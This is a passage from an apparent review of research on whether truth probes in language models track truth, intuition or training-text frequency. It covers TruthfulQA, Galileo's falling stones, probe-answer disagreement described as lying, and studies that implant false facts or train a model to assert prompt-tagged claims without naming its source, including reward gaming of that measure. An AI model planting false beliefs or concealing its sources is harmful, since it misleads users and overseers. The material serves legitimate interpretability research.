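### Galileo's two stones

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo argued against the intuitive claim without appealing to any measurement. He imagined a large stone that falls with a speed of eight and a small one that falls with a speed of four. His argument uses three claims:

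1. A heavier stone always falls faster than a lighter one.
2. If someone ties a slow stone to a fast one, the pair falls at a speed between the two.
3. The tied pair is a single object, heavier than either stone.

The second claim implies that the pair falls at a speed below eight, but the first and third together imply a speed above eight. The three claims therefore can't all be true, and Galileo concluded that the first is false.

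This gives researchers a coherence test. At most two of the claims can be true in any possible situation, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 2

If a probe gives the second claim 0.9 and the third 0.95, any score above 0.15 for the first is incoherent, whatever the laws of physics are. A model could also avoid the contradiction by rejecting the second or third claim, for example because it counts tied stones as two objects. Researchers should therefore score all three claims and also ask the model which ones it accepts.

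The argument also applies in air, where many people's experience supports the intuitive claim. If the iron and wooden balls are tied side by side with a short string, they have a combined mass of 4.4 kilograms and about twice the drag of one ball. Their drag equals their weight at about 99 meters per second, which is between the speeds for the separate balls. The pair is heavier than the iron ball but falls more slowly because it has less weight relative to its drag, so the first claim fails in air too.

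The argument shows that speed can't always increase with weight, but it doesn't rule out that iron falls faster than wood because of some other property of the material. The test should therefore specify that the stones are made of the same material.

Researchers can also put the second and third claims in the prompt and check whether the score for the first one falls. Since irrelevant text often shifts probe scores, they need a control, such as the same passage with the stones left untied. The score should fall more after the argument than after the control. A model may also have memorized the argument, which appears in many books on physics and philosophy. A less familiar version could use two sleds of different weights on a frictionless slope. The sleds also accelerate equally, and the same three claims about them lead to the same contradiction.

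### Truths that textbooks repeat

The main weakness of testing with counterintuitive facts is that textbooks repeat the best-known ones. Many textbooks mention that the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon in 1971 and that they landed at the same time. A probe could therefore pass by tracking expert consensus or agreement with most of the training text. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the latter as a simple kind of "truth".

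The same weakness affects the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, which comes closest to separating truth from belief. When the model played no character, truths that an era rejected, such as germ theory before the 1850s, scored slightly lower than truths the era accepted. But this held for only 9 of the 15 characters, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The probe therefore doesn't seem to have tracked historical belief. It may still have tracked text frequency, because modern books assert germ theory and mention the luminiferous aether mainly to deny that it exists.

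The test is more informative for misconceptions that people repeat more often than they correct. Researchers can find these misconceptions only if they know what the training text contains.

### Counting claims in training text

A program can search a public collection of training text, such as OLMo's, by building a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. All copies of a phrase are then next to one another in the list, so the program can count them quickly without reading the whole collection.

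A count of a phrase isn't yet a count of a claim. "Heavier objects fall faster" also appears in "It is a myth that heavier objects fall faster." Researchers therefore need several steps:

1. Write many wordings of the claim and of its correction, and retrieve the passages that contain them.
2. Take a random sample of the passages, and have people or a model sort them into those that assert the claim, those that deny it and those that do neither.
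3. Multiply the total number of passages by each share.
4. Count a document once for each time the developers used it in training, and include the later stages of training.

Suppose a search finds 12,000 passages, and in a sample of 200, 40 assert the misconception, 140 deny it and 20 do neither. This gives estimates of 2,400 assertions and 8,400 denials in the full set. With a sample of this size, the number of assertions could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,700 to 3,100. Using the raw count would mean treating all 12,000 passages as support for the misconception.

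A single number can then summarize the balance:

balance = log₁₀[(denials + 1)/(assertions + 1)]

The 1s prevent division by zero. In this example, the balance is 0.54, so denials are more common than assertions. A misconception with 300 assertions and 3 denials would have a balance of −1.88. Krestnikov's small models favored a false rule when it appeared more often than the correct one in training, so truth and text frequency are most likely to differ for claims with a negative balance.

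A model is most likely to be wrong about counterintuitive facts, so researchers should use the ones it gets right. Researchers can also control the balance of text for and against a claim by training a model on invented documents, as *Believe It or Not* (2025) does with false claims such as an incorrect law of gravity.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the best-known collection of misconceptions, *TruthfulQA*. It has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They wanted to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. They tried their early questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them.

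The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative.

Larger models usually did worse. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues expected this because larger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its mistakes.

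Another explanation was that large models handled the questions' wording poorly. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these controls, so sentence form alone can't explain the result. Lin and colleagues did not count how often the training text asserted each misconception. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the falsehoods as frequent in training data, which is plausible, but corrections of a common misconception may appear even more often.

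#### Disputed labels

A claim is labeled true only if it is literally true of the real world. To check the labels, one outside researcher chose between a true and a false answer to 100 questions and disagreed with the label on 7. Another answered 250 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the outside researchers' mistakes. If 7% of the labels were wrong, a perfect truth probe would appear to be 93% accurate.

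Some answers also change over time. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found four time-sensitive pairs in a widely used selection of 100. A probe for a model with a later training cutoff might lose points for correct answers to such questions because the answer key is out of date.

#### Later models

The trend toward worse performance in larger models did not last. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the best one they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Training models to be truthful explains part of the change. Larger models also seem to do better when they have been trained only to predict text, but Evans and colleagues are unsure how far this holds when models answer in their own words.

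They do not explain the improvement in these base models. A better model may have learned to tell reliable text from unreliable text, as the persona account predicts. Its training text may also include the questions and answers, which have been public since 2021.

Recent TruthfulQA rankings are a poor guide to how the strongest models perform. In May 2026, the top score on one public leaderboard was 66.9%, by a model with 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the strongest models weren't listed. TruthfulQA is therefore more useful now as a source of misconceptions to test models on than as a measure of progress.

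#### Cues in the wording

Evans and colleagues also released a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, because some models could have exploited patterns among the longer lists of options. Namjoo and colleagues checked its 790 pairs for other cues. They trained a classifier on six features of the answers alone, including length, hedging and negation, and it was 69% accurate. Negation contributed most, because the right answer is often "No".

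They then tested whether such cues also mislead classifiers that use a model's internal representations. They trained classifiers for nine models on TruthfulQA and tested them on 131 new pairs that reversed the cues, with the negation, hedging and extra words in the false answer and a plain positive statement as the true answer. They repeated the training with 476 pairs whose labels the six cues could barely predict. The table gives accuracy on the reversed pairs for four of the models and for the cues alone.

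| Classifier uses | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 45% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 43% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 63% |
| The six cues alone | 0% | 0% |

Five of the nine classifiers were below chance after training on the full set. For the top three models in the table, training on a random selection of 476 pairs did not help, so the improvement came from removing the cues. Even on new questions without reversed cues, most of the classifiers were only 60% to 68% accurate after training on the full set, so we can infer little from their failures about what larger models represent.

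The result suggests that a probe trained on misconceptions may learn to associate "no" with true answers. Training on ordinary statements avoids this if both the training and test sets balance negation across true and false statements. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaned set may still contain cues they didn't look for.

### Physics questions that models have not seen

Physics teachers have written standard tests, called concept inventories, in which many wrong options match students' common mistakes. Most of these tests have been online for years, so a model may have memorized the answers. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept*, used a new inventory that was not online when they ran their study. It has 21 questions about how motion appears to different observers. The researchers gave each question to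 three models 30 times in December 2025 and January 2026.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode off | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode on | 85–86% |
| 267 first-year physics students | 62% |

One question extends the falling-bodies example to a freely falling pendulum with a rigid rod. Gravity accelerates every part of the pendulum equally, so for an observer falling with it, gravity has no effect and the weight on the end moves in a circle at constant speed. Only about 31% of the students chose this answer. Both Gemini models chose it every time, while GPT-5.2 chose it in 60% of attempts with its reasoning mode off and in every attempt with it on.

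The models' mistakes mostly came from misreading the drawings. GPT-5.2 answered a question about a drone crossing a river wrong all 30 times, while about 84% of the students got it right. The model misread the drone's path and then applied correct physics to the misread path. When a model failed a question, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer, which often wasn't the wrong answer students chose most. Earlier research had found that chatbots' wrong answers often matched common student misconceptions. The difference may reflect a real change in the models, although the studies used different tests and models.

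These results suggest that recent models can often apply familiar physics to new situations where students' intuitions fail. The results don't show what the models represent, because Tufino and colleagues studied only the models' written output.

Researchers could use concept inventories to measure which answers people find intuitive instead of guessing. On one question, 40% of the students chose the same wrong option, while all three models answered correctly in every attempt. Researchers could write that option and the correct answer as statements, describe the question's drawing in words, and score both statements with a probe on an open model. The labels would be imperfect because physics students have already had some instruction.

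### Separating truth, intuition and text frequency

As of December 2026, no study appears to have varied truth, intuition and text frequency independently. Sturgeon and colleagues varied truth and historical belief but did not measure text frequency. Namjoo and colleagues changed the wording of answers, and Tufino and colleagues used new questions but no probes.

A full test needs eight groups of statements. The examples in the table rely on guesses about text frequency that researchers would have to check.

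| | Texts mostly assert it | Texts mostly deny it |
|---|---|---|
| True, intuitive | In air, a hammer lands before a feather | In air, the iron ball lands before the wooden one |
| True, counterintuitive | In a vacuum, the two balls land together | The correction of a misconception that people mostly repeat |
| False, intuitive | A misconception that people mostly repeat | In a vacuum, the iron ball lands first |
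| False, counterintuitive | In air, the iron ball does not land first | In air, a feather lands before a hammer |

The falling-bodies examples cover six of the groups but not the two that involve a misconception people repeat more often than they deny. Researchers could look for candidates in TruthfulQA, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but they would have to count how often texts assert and deny each one. Claims that texts rarely mention, such as answers to new physics questions, would form a separate group.

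The two missing groups are the most informative because intuition and text frequency both favor the misconception over its correction. A probe that tracked either one, or any average of the two, would rank the misconception higher. A probe that ranked most such pairs correctly would have to be using something else, but that could still be expert consensus, because experts' findings supply the labels.

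## Whether the model relies on the representation

A probe could pass all of these tests and still be reading information that the model never uses. Such a probe would not have found a truth representation.

### Evidence of use

The most direct evidence comes from changing the activations. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction and so changed a model's true-or-false answers. This shows that the output responds to the direction, but not that the model normally depends on it. To test for dependence, researchers can remove the direction w from an activation h:

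h′ = h − [(w · h)/(w · w)] · w

In the invented example of a probe, w = (2, 1) and "Paris is in France" has h = (3, 3). The fraction is 9/5, or 1.8, so the new activation is (3, 3) − 1.8 · (2, 1) = (−0.6, 1.2). Its product with w is zero, as it would be for any other statement, so later layers can no longer use position along w to tell true from false. If the model's answers get worse, it was probably relying on w. If the answers don't get worse, the model may not have used w, or it may have got the same information from another direction. Researchers also need to remove an unrelated direction as a control, since any damage to the activations can make answers worse.

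Effects on later reasoning are more convincing than effects on whether the model writes "true" or "false", because an intervention might only make the word "true" more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example avoids this problem because the effect shows up in the model's advice. Researchers could add a control by applying the same intervention to an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the umbrella's color, which should leave the advice unchanged.

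Agreement between a probe and the model's answers is the weakest evidence that the model relies on the representation, because both could depend on something else. Disagreement is even harder to interpret, since the model may not use the representation when it answers, or the probe may be wrong.

### Why probes and answers disagree

By 2023, several groups had found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some described the difference as lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested whether this description fit two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They trained a linear probe on the final layer and compared it with the model's answers on three sets of questions: yes-no search queries (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). They also tried a weighted average of the probe's and the model's answers, and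 the table gives its accuracy where it beat the probe.

| Questions | Model | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

A disagreement between the probe and the model resembles lying only when the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. More often, the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure, or each did better on different questions. The probes were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Liu and colleagues conclude that this explains much of the probes' advantage.

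CREAK did have many lie-like cases, but the models' answers on that dataset were barely better than guessing. The models may have handled the prompt badly, and the researchers suspect that a better prompt exists. The comparison also favored the probes, which had learned from labeled examples while the models had not. When GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on correct answers, its own answers beat the original model's probe on SciQ and CREAK, but not on BoolQ.

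On SciQ, the weighted average was clearly better than the probe alone, so the model's answers must have depended on information that the probe missed. A probe's direction can therefore be at most part of what determines an answer.

### Knowledge that a model does not state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison more even by scoring the same candidate answers in different ways. It measures knowledge of a question by K, the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, which is much like an AUROC for a single question.

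An external method can use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it writes "True" when asked to check the answer. An internal method, here a linear classifier, can use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method has a clearly higher K than every external one.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and they added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. The internal K was higher than the best external K in all three models, by a relative 40% on average (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so its size depends on the model.

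In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never written it. Letting the classifier choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's usual answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have improved by a further 40% if the model had sampled the answers the classifier would have picked.

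Some of the gap may arise because the classifier was trained on labeled questions and the external methods were not. The 9% needs another control, because the correct answers in those cases came from a dataset and the wrong ones from the model. Adding an incorrect name from the same dataset would show whether the classifier responds to an answer's correctness or to its source.

If the result holds, it shows why researchers should test use separately for each task. A state might rank "Jane" above every other name for someone's spouse but never make the model write "Jane". That state fails the criterion of use for writing answers, but it might still affect how the model responds when a user suggests "Jane" and asks whether that is right.

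### Implanting false facts

An implanted fact is a false claim that researchers train a model to accept. The training changes what the model takes to be true without changing what is true, which allows a test that ordinary statements don't. *Believe It or Not* implanted 24 such claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and sorted them by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

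| Category | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Blatant falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

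Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force, whereas the implanted law would leave an eighth.

The post-cutoff category is the least clear. The model favored many of these claims before any training, because they deny surprising events that happened. One claim in the paper's list describes the June 2025 shooting of Minnesota lawmakers much as it occurred, so it is unclear what was false about the claim.

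The researchers compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation starts, asserts the claim. They wrote 20 versions with a Claude model and kept the most effective.
- **Direct editing:** an algorithm called AlphaEdit changes the weights in one layer to replace one association with another, such as baking cakes at 350°F with baking them at 450°F.
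- **Fine-tuning on invented documents:** a language model writes 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the claim as true. The researchers then train the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

#### Generality

To test whether a model used the claim about cakes, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. None of these requests mentions the claim, but a hotter oven would affect all three. After prompting or fine-tuning, models usually gave answers that fit the implanted claim, though less often when the claim was blatantly false. The false law of gravity even affected the models' estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing rarely had such effects.

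These indirect effects were less common in models trained on paraphrases of a single description than in models trained on varied documents, even though both answered direct questions about the claim equally well. A test with only direct questions would have missed this difference.

#### Robustness

The researchers then challenged the models by telling them they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking them to find errors in a text that contained the claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models often abandoned claims they had been given in a prompt but mostly kept those they had been fine-tuned on, except for some of the blatant falsehoods. Extra reasoning made little difference to a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

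Authoritative evidence in the prompt was much more effective, but when that evidence supported the false claims, it also moved the original model toward them. So if a model abandons a claim when its prompt includes a convincing web page, that is weak evidence that the model hadn't accepted the claim.

Replacing the people and institutions in the training documents with more or less credible ones made no clear difference to whether the model accepted the claims. This doesn't fit the persona account well, although fine-tuning may work differently from the original training. Even when every document was labeled as false, the model still accepted the claims unless they were blatantly false. Training on conversations that told the model to pretend a claim was true did prevent acceptance, since the model stopped treating the claim as true once the researchers removed that instruction.

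#### What the probes detected

For the internal test, the researchers trained a logistic probe at layer 35 of the edited model, using 200 true and false statements about which category an encyclopedia entry belongs to. They then applied the probe to two-option questions about each implanted claim. A question counted as a success only if the probe labeled the implanted answer true and the correct answer false. Random labels would meet this criterion a quarter of the time.

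Both prompting and fine-tuning had high success rates for most claims, but not for the most blatant falsehoods. This probe alone therefore couldn't separate claims the model would defend from claims it would soon abandon. Adding the warning about false training separated them better, because it lowered the probe's measure of acceptance more for prompted claims than for fine-tuned ones. The warning had a similar effect on the models' answers.

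A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to tell true from false, counting the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognizing content from invented documents.

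The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about post-cutoff events and three of the five about earlier events. Leaving out the implanted true facts made detection easier, but the probe still classified the post-cutoff claims and some of the claims about earlier events as true.

The paper describes the claims that passed the test as linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge, which is too strong. The test shows only that a direction learned from the other 59 subjects did not separate the two on the remaining subject. Each activation has thousands of numbers, so some direction would almost certainly separate the two in any small set of statements.

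### What it means when a probe follows a falsehood

The researchers trained Llama on a false law of gravity. The implanted claim remained false, and the table shows how various readouts should respond to it.

| What the score follows | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | low | low |
| What most people believe | low | low |
| What the model takes to be true | low | high |
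| What the model's training text asserts | low | high, if the new documents outweigh the old text |

Implanting a claim in a model doesn't change whether the claim is true or how many people actually believe it. If a probe's score for the claim rises afterwards, the probe can't be tracking either of those. The rise is consistent with a state that marks what the model takes to be true, especially if the model also reasons from the claim and defends it.

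This is evidence for a truth representation and against a simple view of what probes detect. A state that marks content as true must be able to mark it wrongly, and here it apparently did. The remaining step in Harding's test for misrepresentation would be to push the activation for the implanted claim back toward "false". If the model then gave the correct law of gravity and used it in calculations, that would be evidence that the wrong mark had caused the wrong answers.

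The table also shows a weakness of fine-tuning on documents, which changes both what the model accepts and what its training text asserts. The conversations about pretending could help separate these, because they repeat the false claim but the model doesn't go on to treat it as true. After training on them, a probe that tracks the text should score the claim higher, while one that tracks acceptance should not.

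### Why blatant falsehoods stay distinguishable

One likely reason is that the model only partly accepts the false claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could call it false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. A faithful probe should not treat such a claim like ordinary knowledge. The inverse-square law is also connected to many other things the model learned, such as how planets stay in orbit, and fine-tuning on one claim may not change them all. Consistent with this, the probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted how fully the model adopted the claim after fine-tuning, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures.

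The invented documents may also have left traces unrelated to truth. The researchers broke the stricter probe's direction into interpretable features. The features that lowered the probe's score included false geographical and historical claims and unsupported theories, as expected, but also impossible hypothetical scenarios. The features that raised it included statistical normality and cautious, traditional choices.

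The training documents often described the implanted claims as surprising, and they used words of that kind much more than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have detected that the model had learned a claim as something unexpected. True but counterintuitive claims could have the same problem, because popular articles often introduce them as surprising too. The researchers point out that a model can represent a claim in a distinctive way and still accept it.

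### Models trained on different invented worlds

The standard probe came from the edited model, so fine-tuning could have affected the probe as well as the claim. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson avoided this in *Social Priors* (October 2026) by fixing the direction before fine-tuning. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents describing why people use AI assistants. Most users want to help others in one set, exploit people in another, advance their own legitimate goals in a third and simply finish a task in the fourth. The sets cover the same people and tasks and differ only in the motive.

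They found a truth direction in the original model using sentences about cities and Spanish translations, including negated versions, as Bürger and colleagues recommend. They then applied it unchanged to all four trained models. In each model's activations, the claims of its own world fell further toward "true" than the claims of the other worlds. The pattern also held when they negated the claims, so familiar wording alone doesn't explain it.

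The four descriptions of why people use AI are mutually exclusive, so at most one can be right, yet the same direction favored a different one in each model. Whichever is right, if any, the direction must have tracked something about the models rather than the world. It could be what each model takes to be true, but it could also be probability, since each model would assign a higher probability to sentences that agree with its documents.

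The training also changed the models' behavior. In one game, a player can send up to $10 to a partner, who may return part of it. When told that its partner had repeatedly kept the money, the model trained on text about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 if the partner was a person and $7.19 if it was a random device. This model also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models.

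These effects show that the models used what they had learned in decisions the documents never described. But the truth direction may not have produced those decisions, because the same training could have changed both separately. Kumar and colleagues could test this by shifting the model's representation of the claim about users along the truth direction and checking whether the model sends more money.

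### Training a model to accept any fact in its prompt

Fine-tuning a model separately for every false claim is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) instead trained a single model to accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training example contained a tagged claim, usually false, followed by an invented document that treated the claim as true. They then put new claims in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. They wanted it to assert each claim as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt.

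On simple questions about new claims, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These figures seem to include some answers that cited the prompt, because an appendix gives lower rates for answers that didn't. Those rates were about 54% after 100 facts and 76% after 4,000. A model with 27 billion parameters cited the prompt more often. It acted on about 90% of the claims, but its rate without citing the prompt never exceeded 20%.

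Results were weaker for events after the knowledge cutoff, which had been among the easiest to implant by ordinary fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no other information about these events and so attributes the claim to its prompt. The lower rate may therefore reflect how acceptance was measured more than whether the model accepted the claims. A person who learned of an election from a single news report might reasonably mention the report and still believe it.

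#### Looking for signs of disbelief

The paper uses a Jacobian lens to check whether the model internally marked the claims as false. The lens translates a middle layer's activation into the words it makes more likely. The paper counts words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the top ten, from the closing tag onward, and averages over layers 16 to 28.

| Model and claim | Average number of falsity words |
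|---|---|
| Original model, true claim | 0.007 |
| Original model, false claim | 0.534 |
| Model fine-tuned on one false claim, that claim | 0.006 |
| Model fine-tuned on one false claim, other false claims | 0.324 |
| Model trained to accept tagged claims, true claim | 0.010 |
| Model trained to accept tagged claims, false claim | 0.013 |

The trained model shows almost no sign of disbelief, but the training may have made the lens less sensitive. For well-known false statements outside the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. The lens also failed to predict which claims the trained model would give up when a user objected twice (correlation 0.03). A measure of what a model takes to be true should predict this at least partly.

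#### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger tried to reduce the citations with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model when it acted as if the claim were true and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. The model's belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched models fine-tuned on a single claim.

They warn that these higher rates are harder to trust, because the training rewarded almost exactly what the main test measures. The model could have learned to stop naming its source without accepting the claims any more than before. In an earlier version, 17% of the responses that earned the reward didn't really show belief. They kept the lens out of the reward so that it could serve as a separate check. After this training, the model tended to defend a claim less often when the lens showed more falsity words for it (correlation −0.37).

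The warning applies to truth probes too. If developers reward a model for high probe scores on its own statements, the model could become more truthful, or its activations could shift so that false statements also score highly. Scores would rise either way, so researchers would need a measure not used in training to tell which had happened.
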